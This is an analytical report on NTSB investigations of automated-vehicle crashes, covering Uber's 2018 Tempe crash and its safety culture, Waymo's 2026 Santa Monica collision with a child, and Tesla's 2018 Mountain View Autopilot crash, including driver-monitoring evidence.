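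The last row shows the effect of removing both the one-second wait and the rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable. If only the wait had been removed, the software would still have just sounded its alert and slowed gradually, because it could not have prevented the crash within its limits. Even with both rules removed, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the software limited how quickly braking could build up, and the car would have covered most of the remaining distance before braking hard. Also raising that limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber did after the crash, would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

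Earlier recognition would have mattered more than any of these changes. Even under its original limits, Uber's software could have stopped the car if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point, it classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane.

### Volvo's simulation

Volvo ran a simulation to show how its own collision warning and emergency braking, which were off at the time of the crash, would have responded. Volvo held the car's known position and speed fixed and created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the videos.

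In the simulation, Volvo's system detected that the pedestrian was on a collision path when she was 50 metres away, fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

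In the 17 successful runs, slowing the car gave Herzberg time to walk out of its path, so the result depends on how she moved. Volvo assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, but in the video she looks over her shoulder towards the car about a second before impact. If the sound of hard braking had made her stop or step back, the car could still have hit her in some of these runs, although at a much lower speed than in the real crash.

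Volvo also assumed ideal sensors, which is a larger problem. Uber's system had detected Herzberg early and then repeatedly misclassified her. A simulation with ideal sensors cannot show whether Volvo's camera and radar would have had similar trouble with a person pushing a bicycle at night. At the car's speed, 50 metres is about 2.5 seconds of travel, so the simulated warning came almost as soon as she was in range. Any extra time needed to classify her would have delayed the warning.

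The crash was also at the limit of what Volvo's system could handle. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was traveling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. The system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing to under 10 mph would have required that full reduction, even allowing for the few miles per hour the car was losing before its planned turn.

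Volvo had an interest in showing that its factory equipment would have worked, so the independent tests are stronger evidence. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for consumers, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. That car avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, which is slower than the car at Tempe was travelling. Thatcham Research tested the same model at the same speed as in the Tempe crash, using a motorised dummy that pushed a bicycle across the road. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB does not mention whether Thatcham ran the test in the dark.

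The NTSB concluded only that Volvo's systems "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Both the braking and the warning could have helped. An operator alerted 2.5 seconds before impact would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake fully, which is enough time for someone who responds quickly.

### A child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, five days after one of its cars hit a child, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published a claim about whether the crash could have been avoided. The car had an automated driving system that Waymo classes as Level 4, and nobody was on board.

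NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed the road quickly, emerging from behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

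Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo did not name the model or publish the calculation. The model may be the one in Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), which represents an unimpaired driver who is already watching the conflict. Waymo built that model because an earlier study had compared its software with the real drivers in a set of crashes, some of whom might have been drunk, drowsy or distracted. The model is a harder test than those drivers, and Waymo wrote that the driver it represents "simply does not exist in the human population".

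The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the speed of 17 mph but gives no speed at impact, so only Waymo has reported the figure of under 6 mph so far. If both of Waymo's impact speeds are right, and the modelled human brakes as hard as the car did, at an assumed 7 to 8 m/s², then the difference between them comes from the human starting to brake only about 0.3 seconds later than the software. That is a plausible advantage for a computer, and it matters at such short range. A pedestrian hit at 6 mph is much less likely to be seriously injured than one hit at 14 mph.

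### A driver who had already slowed down

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that calling a crash unavoidable can be unconvincing once one considers how a careful and competent driver would have reacted to the risks at that location. He also told Axios, for its *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

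There were plenty of warning signs that morning. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the agency plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at such times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. By then, the NTSB was also investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

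Waymo's own figures suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been doing 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same place. It slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her, which takes the same distance as braking from about 16 mph to a stop, since 17² − 6² is roughly 16². The human driver in Waymo's model, who would have hit her at 14 mph and so must have reacted later, would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. These estimates, which come from neither Waymo nor the NTSB, assume steady braking and rely on Waymo's rounded speeds. They also leave out the extra time that a slower car would have given the girl, who had nearly crossed its path when it hit her.

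The car was within the speed limit when the crash happened, in a 25 mph school zone about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, since a car doing 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the car had just turned at a junction and may have been accelerating, so it could have passed 15 mph only after leaving the slower zone. Waymo's log should show the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone, but the NTSB has not yet published that speed.

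Waymo and Koopman could therefore both be right, because they compare the car with different drivers. Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appeared, with the human driver apparently also going 17 mph, so it tests reaction time, where a computer has an advantage, but not the earlier choice of speed. Koopman's careful driver may react more slowly than the computer but still avoid the crash by already driving at a lower speed.

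The choice of comparison also affects the earlier cases. At Williston, an attentive driver would have avoided the truck, but another manufacturer's 2016 emergency braking system would probably have made no difference, because none of the systems NHTSA surveyed was designed for crossing traffic. At Tempe, the Board's hypothetical attentive operator could probably have stopped, but the Board also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. An operator who behaved as that research predicts might well have failed to notice Herzberg too. The attentive operator is the right comparison for deciding whether the actual operator did her job, but the research is a better guide to whether Uber should have relied on her.

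Koopman's comparison also has a weakness. A car can avoid almost any collision of this kind if it is going slowly enough, and the right speed is easy to choose once we know that a child ran out. Waymo can fairly reply that its car was travelling 8 mph below the posted limit. To judge whether the car should have gone slower, investigators would need a standard that doesn't depend on hindsight, such as how fast careful drivers pass that school during drop-off.

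## Uber's safety culture

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. But it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have expected it from one of its operators eventually. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". Investigators therefore examined what Uber had done to prevent such a lapse or limit the harm. The Board concluded that the company had done too little and blamed an "inadequate safety culture" in Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group.

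### Ideas from nuclear power and aviation

The NTSB defines safety culture as the "individual and group values, perceptions, attitudes, and competencies" that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. It adapted this from a 1993 definition by a British advisory committee on nuclear installations, but left out the phrase "patterns of behaviour". The omission is a little odd, because nearly all the NTSB's evidence about Uber concerns what people did or failed to do.

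A safety management system is the formal machinery that supports such a culture. The NTSB took its description from the Federal Aviation Administration, which divides the system into four parts:

- Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities.
- Risk management determines when an organisation needs new or different protections.
- Safety assurance checks whether the existing protections work and looks for new risks.
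- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

To address phone use by test operators, the policy would be to ban it, and promotion would mean teaching operators about the ban. Risk management would mean deciding whether a ban is enough for someone sitting alone in a car that drives itself, and assurance would mean checking the video. Uber banned phone use and taught operators about the ban, but it checked little of the video.

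### No safety plan and no safety manager

Uber's self-driving division grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 in about three years, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Its Tempe centre had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars. The division had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Uber's general company values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets", served as guidance instead.

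The head of operations also served as safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and judging how risky they were.

Uber's handling of jaywalking is the best evidence that its risk assessment was poor. Its instructors used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber knew about the hazard but relied largely on the operator to handle it. A formal assessment would have listed the hazard and considered what would protect a pedestrian if both the software and the operator failed.

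A safety manager might have prevented the crash by insisting on another layer of protection, though perhaps only with the authority to stop testing. The lack of a safety manager and a safety plan helps to explain why Uber made several risky decisions, but its link to Herzberg's death is indirect.

### From two operators to one

When Uber hired the operator in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and used a laptop to record, or "tag", anything unusual the car did. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It had replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet on the dashboard, and it told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. The operator began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Claims Journal (2019) reported that other companies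 put a second person in the car for added safety.

The NTSB criticised the change to a single operator because it gave that person more to do, including tablet work that sometimes took their eyes off the road, and left nobody else to watch for hazards. The extra work played no part in this crash, because the operator did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes. The loss of the second person probably contributed, because the operator would have been much less likely to stream a television show for the whole trip with a colleague sitting beside her. The colleague might not have been able to warn her, because someone busy with tagging might not have noticed Herzberg, and would have had to shout in time for the operator to brake.

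Removing the second operator also weakened Uber's other checks. The company encouraged operators to report each other's infractions, and managers usually looked at the in-car video only after such a report. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her.

### The phone ban

Uber's policy banned operators from using hand-held devices while driving a test car, and from texting or dialling even when stopped in traffic. Trainers went through the policy with new operators, and posters by the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated it. The operator had signed a general agreement to follow company policies, but not a separate phone policy. The Board counted this against Uber because separate documents were normal practice in the industry. Another signature would probably have made no difference because, according to Landsberg, the operator knew about the ban.

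Enforcement was a more serious problem. Uber's policy classed phone use at the wheel as a "critical" infraction and set dismissal as the penalty. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the month before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators doing this. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The number of offenders was probably higher, because managers checked the video infrequently and Uber could not document how often they did so.

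Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed this operator's video. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. More frequent reviews could have exposed an existing habit of looking away from the road, or deterred her by making her likely to be caught. But the NTSB analysed her glances only for the night of the crash, so it is unclear whether earlier recordings would have shown such a habit.

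A system that warned operators as soon as they looked away would have been more useful than video reviewed later. Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports (2019), said that without effective monitoring, "any human in the car is being set up to fail". After the crash, Uber installed such a system, which sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The operator's last look down lasted about five seconds, so the chime might have come too late to save Herzberg. But the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, and an alarm then might well have persuaded her to put the phone away.

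### Switching off Volvo's safety systems

Volvo had made it possible for Uber to switch off the factory collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said this was to avoid the risk of radar interference and conflicting brake commands.

These were real engineering problems, but they did not rule out every alternative. Volvo's collision warning only alerts the driver, so the conflict over braking did not apply to it, although interference might still have made it unreliable. Uber and Volvo had solved both problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash. They could presumably have done so earlier if they had delayed the tests.

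No federal safety standard required the systems, so Uber broke none by switching them off. The Board objected that Uber had done so "without replacing their full capabilities", which removed a layer of protection. Uber's own restrictive braking rules did not make up for the loss.

Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's emergency braking has a more direct link to the outcome than any of its other decisions outside its own software, because that braking did not depend on the operator's attention. Volvo's simulation and the independent tests suggest that it would at least have slowed the car considerably. The Board thought that losing one layer of protection would have mattered less if others had remained. But Uber had also restricted its own software's braking and removed the second operator, so the main protection against a software mistake was one person whose attention Uber rarely checked.

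### Weaknesses that did not cause the crash

Some of the evidence shows only that Uber was careless about its own rules. Its policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. But the only operators it tested before employment were those who started by May 2017, and it never tested the Tempe operator, even though her supervisor came to the scene. Its only guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished. The Board found that neither drugs nor fatigue had affected the operator, so better policies on these would not have prevented Herzberg's death. But it cited the neglected drug tests as a sign of Uber's weak commitment to safety.

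Uber's earlier crash record is even weaker evidence. From September 2016 to March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. The test car hit something in only two cases. It struck a bent bollard leaning into its lane in one, and a parked car in the other, after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

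None of these incidents resembled the Tempe crash, and the NTSB does not give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The Board did not use the crash record in its argument about safety culture. The record could have reassured Uber's managers, since other drivers had caused most of the collisions. A company that relies on crashes to identify risks will miss hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The operators' frequent encounters with jaywalkers were a more useful warning than these collisions.

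### Was the culture to blame?

The Board described Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". This explanation is partly circular, because it inferred the weak culture mostly from those same failures. The Board also examined only one developer in detail, and almost any company's procedures would look worse after a fatal crash.

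The Board was not judging Uber purely in hindsight. In March 2015, three years before the crash, SAE International had published guidelines for testing automated vehicles on public roads, which covered the training and oversight of operators. Uber had also used a second operator until the autumn before the crash.

The individual decisions are therefore easier to fault than to attribute to a single culture. Pressure to grow or to meet a schedule could also explain them, and Uber said that using one operator per car let it run more cars. But "safety culture" is still a useful label, because banning phones more firmly and turning Volvo's automatic braking back on would have addressed this crash but might have missed the next hazard.

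### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber carried out an internal review and hired a consultancy to examine its safety culture. The internal review recommended that cars consistently pass simulated and track tests before going on the road, which suggests that Uber had not always required this. The consultants recommended a safety management system, a senior manager for operational safety and unannounced checks on operators.

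When Uber resumed testing, it again put two people in each car. These operators had at least 30 hours of training and could spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. They signed a separate phone policy, and any employee could ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. An aviation safety specialist led the work on a safety management system, which was still at an early stage in May 2019. Uber expected to need four or five years to complete it.

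The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but in its formal findings it said only that Uber's measures "begin" to address the problems. That caution was justified because much of the management system was still a plan, although the second operator and the new cameras were already in use. A news report, *NTSB US oversight of selfdriving vehicles is lacking*, adds that the agency praised Uber's transparency. It quotes Nat Beuse, the division's head of safety, as saying that Uber deeply regretted Herzberg's death and remained committed to improving its programme.

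### The recommendations and their fate

The Board made six recommendations. Letters from NTSB (2019), dated 11 December, asked the recipients to reply within 90 days. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* listed two of the six as closed in August 2026:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment if they test, or intend to test, on public roads | Not listed as closed |
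| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments continually, including how developers monitor operators | Not listed as closed |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Not listed as closed |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Not listed as closed |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed 15 December 2020 |
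| Uber | Complete its safety management system | Closed 26 April 2024 |

The NTSB does not explain in its list why it closed the last two. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division, so the closure does not show that Uber finished the system. The NTSB also overstates what such a system could do when it writes that one "would have addressed all the issues" that made the testing risky. A management system helps a company find and weigh risks but does not guarantee that it will make the right decision.

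NHTSA's guidance already named 12 areas for developers to cover in voluntary self-assessments, but the agency did not evaluate the reports. By November 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing automated vehicles with an operator.

NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March and declined to make the reports mandatory. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information for safety, and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The lack of agreement is a reasonable argument against grading the reports but a weak one against requiring them, since NHTSA could have collected and published them without grading them.

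Still, a mandatory report might not have prevented Herzberg's death, because NHTSA's guidance only encouraged developers "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor driver engagement. Uber could have met that standard without checking its operators any more often. The second recommendation, that NHTSA evaluate the safeguards, was therefore more important than the first.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt pressed for mandatory reports at a Senate hearing, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. The article notes that cost is the main reason for many refusals of NTSB recommendations. Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of safety regulations, but the NTSB does not have to do this for its recommendations. The NTSB again listed recommendations that needed action in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework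 for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), a response to NHTSA's early work on a possible rule.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by the time of the Board's report it had not changed its rules for testing automated vehicles with an operator inside. Pennsylvania officials told the Board that the crash had significantly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which calls for a second operator or enhanced training at speeds above 25 mph. Developers in Pennsylvania could legally test without a permit, although all six that were testing had obtained one. The Board presented Pennsylvania and California as examples to follow, but acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules make testing safer.

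## Mountain View, 2018 to 2020: why the car steered into the barrier

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang was heading south to work on US Highway 101 in his Tesla Model X. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. He was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane that continued along the highway. The lane to his left was also for carpools, but it led off the highway to State Route 85.

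The two lanes separated around a gore, a triangle of paved road not meant for traffic. The gore was 630 feet long and had no markings inside it. At its far end, where it was about 17.5 feet wide, a crash attenuator stood in front of a concrete barrier. An attenuator is a cushion that collapses to slow a car gradually, but an earlier crash had already crushed this one.

### The last seven seconds

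Like the Williston car, the Model X kept a running log, which recorded the values below once a second. Its event data recorder supplied the speed at impact. NTSB investigators calculated the distances from the recorded speeds and times.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance to attenuator (feet) | Distance to vehicle ahead (feet) | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 64.2 | 654 | 84 | 1.6° left |
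| 5.9 | 64.1 | 560 | 82 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 63.1 | 466 | 80 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 61.9 | 375 | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 62.4 | 284 | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 65.3 | 190 | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 68.4 | 92 | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 70.8 | 0 | – | – |

Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, 10 mph above the limit, and had chosen the shortest following distance. The Tesla was travelling at about 64 mph because it was following a slower sedan. By 5.9 seconds before impact, the steering wheel had turned 5.6 degrees to the left. In the same log entry, the car's sideways acceleration rose from 0.025 g to 0.122 g, which confirms that the car turned. The car detected no force from Huang's hands on the wheel, so Autosteer turned it.

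Two seconds later the Tesla was near the middle of the gore. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the adaptive cruise control began accelerating the car towards 75 mph. The car hit the attenuator with about 31 percent more kinetic energy than it had when it started to speed up. Huang neither braked nor steered. The Board thought a phone game had probably distracted him.

A dashboard camera in a car on the other side of the highway recorded the sedan continuing in its lane while the Tesla drove through the gore. The footage gave investigators evidence, independent of Tesla, of where the car went, but they had much less evidence of why.

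### Following the wrong line

Autosteer used a forward camera to find the lane markings, and its software predicted the lane's path from them. It normally steered the car down the middle of that path. It also took account of any vehicle directly ahead and any large objects the ultrasonic sensors detected alongside.

As Huang approached the exit, a solid white line separated his lane from the exit lane. At the start of the gore, that line split into a right branch, which marked the left edge of his lane, and a left branch, which marked the right edge of the exit lane. If the software missed the right branch and followed the left one, his lane would have seemed to widen to the left, and its apparent middle would have moved towards the gore.

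The timing fits this explanation, since the turn began between the log entries at 654 and 560 feet from the attenuator, and the line split at about 630 feet. Four days after the crash, NTSB investigators filmed a drive through the site at about the same time of day. The right branch was worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the left branch was easier to see.

The NTSB also considered the sun, which was 26.5 degrees above the horizon and about 6 degrees to the left of the camera's view. On their drive, the investigators saw only minor glare and could make out the lines, but a camera may respond to bright light differently than a person's eyes do.

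Wagman (2020) reports in *Tesla crash* that staff gave more detail about the software's tracking at the Board's public meeting in February 2020. They said that Autosteer tracked the lines on both sides until about five seconds before impact, then lost them and followed lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it picked up a "right high-confidence lane line" while the car was nearly centred in the gore. By then the software was apparently treating the gore as a lane. If the gore widened evenly, it was only about 7 feet wide where the car first appears near its middle, while the real lanes were at least 11.5 feet wide.

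These times differ slightly from the log, which shows the turn at 5.9 seconds. If both are exact, Autosteer started turning while it was still tracking two lines, one of which was probably the wrong one. The staff may have rounded their figure. The final report omits this timing, so it is unclear whether the software first lost the correct line or first chose the wrong one.

### Earlier turns towards the same barrier

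Huang had noticed the problem before. On 19 March, four days before the crash, he told a friend in a Mandarin message that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the "85 separation". He had also told his wife, according to KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot*. His brother told a local television station that the car had turned towards the barrier "seven to 10 times", Good Morning America reported.

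NTSB investigators checked these accounts against the car's log. It held no GPS positions, so they examined 15 days of Huang's morning drives and used his usual route and timing to estimate where the car had been. They found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times Autosteer turned the car left, apparently near the gore, and Huang steered back right within two seconds. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) gives the angle on 27 February as 6 degrees, almost the same as on the day of the crash.

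The 19 March incident matches Huang's message, which makes his account credible. The investigators' search of the log could not confirm or rule out his brother's higher count, because it covered only part of one month and Huang had owned the car since November.

It is also unclear whether Tesla knew about the problem. Huang's brother said that Huang took the car to the dealership, which could not reproduce it. The service records from early March describe a different complaint, that a navigation fault had stopped the cruise control from working. Staff wrote that they were "unable to duplicate" that fault. When investigators asked about the conversation, staff could not remember it.

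The earlier incidents make a one-off fault unlikely. They also make the sun a less convincing explanation, but not the worn markings, which would have been there on every trip. The clocks had not yet gone forward on 27 February, so at 9:31 a.m., when that day's incident happened, the sun was further south than it was at the time of the crash. A calculation from the date, time and place (not the NTSB's) puts it about 13 degrees to the right of the car's heading, rather than 6 degrees to the left, yet the car still turned left.

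### What "system limitations" rests on

The Board concluded that the car left its lane because of limitations in its image-processing software, which the Board could not examine or run. The final report contains no moment-by-moment record of the lane lines the software detected, whereas Uber supplied a comparable record of object classifications for the Tempe investigation.

The Board supports its explanation mainly by ruling out others. Autosteer was on and Huang was not turning the wheel, so he did not steer into the gore. People could see the lane lines, so they had not worn away completely. Fire and impact damage kept investigators from properly examining the steering, but a mechanical fault is unlikely to have turned the car left at the same place on three different days.

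Tesla's own statements supported the conclusion. Before a driver could enable Autosteer, an on-screen message warned against using it where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". In correspondence with the NTSB, Tesla's engineers surmised that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, had identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The NTSB could not test this explanation.

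Board staff said at the meeting that they could not pinpoint why the car turned. They thought it was probably a combination of faded lines, bright sun and the vehicle ahead, according to the Associated Press report that Wagman cites. The sedan stayed in its lane, so it did not lead the Tesla into the gore, but from about 80 feet ahead it might have hidden some of the markings.

Good evidence therefore supports "system limitations" as a description of which part of the car failed, but the term does not identify the error. To fix the software, an engineer would need to know whether it had failed to detect the faded line or had detected it but followed the other one.

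Tesla was already working to improve the recognition of poor and faded lane markings, which was one purpose of the update that had failed to reach Huang's car. The NTSB said it was unknown whether Tesla's later software would have prevented the crash. Uber had tried to answer the same question about the Tempe crash by rerunning it with newer software, but the NTSB mentions no such rerun in its Mountain View report.

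### Why the car did not warn or brake

Tesla had designed this car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, like the Williston car's, to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane. It had not designed them to recognise a crash attenuator, and the log shows neither system responded to this one.

NHTSA did not require them to. Its consumer tests of these systems used only vehicles as targets and went up to 45 mph, and the 2017 Model X had passed. The equivalent European tests included pedestrians and cyclists, but went only to 50 mph. Huang's car was travelling faster than the top speed in either programme, towards an object that neither used as a target.

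Tesla's manual also warned that adaptive cruise control might not brake for stationary obstacles, especially at speeds above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way and reveals one. Huang's Tesla was in a similar situation, except that it changed course rather than the vehicle ahead. Because the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead, it treated the road as clear.

The Board recommended that NHTSA add roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles to its tests. In June 2018, Tesla had added a feature to brake for unidentified objects. It used only the camera to find the end of the clear space ahead, and could act up to 2.5 seconds before a collision. Huang's car was about 245 feet from the attenuator 2.5 seconds before the collision, and braking at an assumed 0.8 g would have stopped it in about 170 feet. But the NTSB describes the feature as mainly meant to warn drivers and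 make crashes less severe, and nobody showed that it would have recognised this attenuator in time.

### The crushed attenuator

On 12 March, 11 days before Huang's crash, a Toyota Prius entered the same gore at more than 75 mph and hit the attenuator. Its driver survived. The California Highway Patrol responded but did not report the damage to Caltrans, the state transport department, although state policy required it to.

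Two Caltrans workers found the damage on 20 March. The department decided that the attenuator needed replacing, but the maintenance supervisor first had to locate a new one, and crews were working 12-hour storm shifts. Workers put out traffic cones and a plastic barricade in the meantime. Video from less than two hours before Huang's crash shows the barricade lying on the ground. After the crash, Caltrans said in a statement quoted by Good Morning America that "replacement work was scheduled", but the NTSB found that nobody had set a date. Caltrans replaced the attenuator on 26 March, three days after the crash.

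The delay was part of a wider problem. In 2016 a bus had hit another attenuator on Highway 101, in San Jose, that had been out of order for 44 days. The NTSB examined the state's repairs in a separate report, published in August 2019, and found that Caltrans had no programme for looking for damaged equipment, did not rank repairs by risk and could not track overdue work accurately. Caltrans later arranged for contractors who could make repairs within 48 hours.

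Caltrans had good reason to give this site priority. Its attenuator had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other at a left exit in the district. Vehicles had hit it at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, so people evidently misjudged this exit too. But those crashes were few for a highway that carried about 245,000 vehicles a day, whereas Autosteer had turned one car towards the gore at least three times in a month. The comparison is loose because nobody counted the drivers who strayed into the gore and recovered.

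The Board concluded that Huang would "most likely" have survived if the attenuator had been working. In crash tests at about 60 mph, attenuators of the same model had kept the forces on occupants within survivable limits, including those in pickup trucks about as heavy as the Tesla. The driver of the Prius that crashed at the same spot went through a larger change in speed than Huang did, but over a longer time, so the forces on him were lower.

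Neither comparison is exact, because a vehicle has about 40 percent more kinetic energy at 71 mph than at 60, and the Prius was faster than the Tesla but much lighter. Still, a working attenuator would have absorbed much of the impact, and the Board's wording, "most likely," allows for these differences.

### How the crash differed from Williston

At Williston, Autopilot kept to its lane but did not react to a crossing truck. An equally inattentive driver using ordinary cruise control would probably have hit the trailer too. At Mountain View, Autosteer created the danger by leaving the lane it was following. If it had stayed there, the car would have passed the barrier safely, even with Huang looking at his phone.

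The evidence against the automation was also more direct at Mountain View, where the log recorded the turn itself. At Williston, investigators had to infer from missing log entries that the system had failed to detect the truck.

The Williston driver had up to ten seconds to notice a truck, while Huang had about six to notice that his car had left its lane. Huang had corrected the same error within two seconds on at least two earlier mornings, so he could have done so again, but only if he was watching when Autosteer made the mistake.

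The remedy the Board had proposed after Williston might not have helped either. Highway 101 is a divided, limited-access road, the kind Tesla intended for Autosteer, so a restriction based only on road type would have let Huang switch it on. A restriction that also covered faded markings might have prevented the crash, but the software would have had to detect the fading with the same camera it used to steer.

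## Establishing what the driver was doing

Huang did not steer back when Autosteer left its lane, which suggests that he was not watching the road, but a steering log cannot show where a driver is looking. Investigators had a different kind of indirect evidence of attention in each of the three core cases. The Williston car recorded when the driver's hands put force on the steering wheel, a camera in Uber's test vehicle filmed the operator, and Huang's phone logged the app he had open.

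### Hands on the wheel at Williston

Autopilot used torque, the turning force on the steering wheel, to measure whether a driver was engaged. If the Williston car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel". If the driver still did nothing, it sounded a chime, then a louder one, and then displayed a second message telling him to put his hands on the wheel. If he ignored all of these warnings, the car would stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. But he could restart the sequence as often as he liked by touching the wheel.

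The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip. According to the NTSB, the car detected his hands on the wheel seven times during those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. Between warnings, it went as long as nearly six minutes without detecting them. The car displayed the first warning message seven times and six of those times went on to sound the first chime, but it never sounded the second. He seems to have touched the wheel mainly to silence the warnings, since the number of touches matches the number of warnings.

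Torque on the steering wheel is evidence only that the driver is touching it, and it is imperfect evidence. The NTSB wrote in its Williston report that the weight of a driver's hands is enough to register, but it noted in its Mountain View report that resting hands can go undetected. Both can be true because a hand hanging on one side of the wheel tends to turn it, while the forces from two hands resting evenly on both sides cancel out. Tesla's software also accepted other inputs in place of torque. In Huang's car, using the turn signal or pressing any button on the steering wheel reset the timer.

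A driver can also watch the road with his hands in his lap, or read a phone with one hand on the wheel. The Board therefore called steering wheel torque a "poor surrogate means" of determining engagement. NHTSA later found that the cars had detected hands on the wheel in all 11 emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, which supports the Board's judgement.

The better evidence that the Williston driver was inattentive is that he did not respond to a truck he could have seen for up to ten seconds. Investigators looked for a cause. He had raised his cruise speed less than two minutes before the crash, so he was presumably awake. His family said he had slept well, and tests for alcohol and other drugs were negative. He had a phone, two laptops and several other internet-connected devices for his work. Investigators found no sign that he was using any of them, but damage made the results for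 the phone and one laptop inconclusive. His sister reported receiving a text from him at 4:03, about half an hour before the crash, but investigators could not trace it to any device. The phone records may therefore have missed some of what he did.

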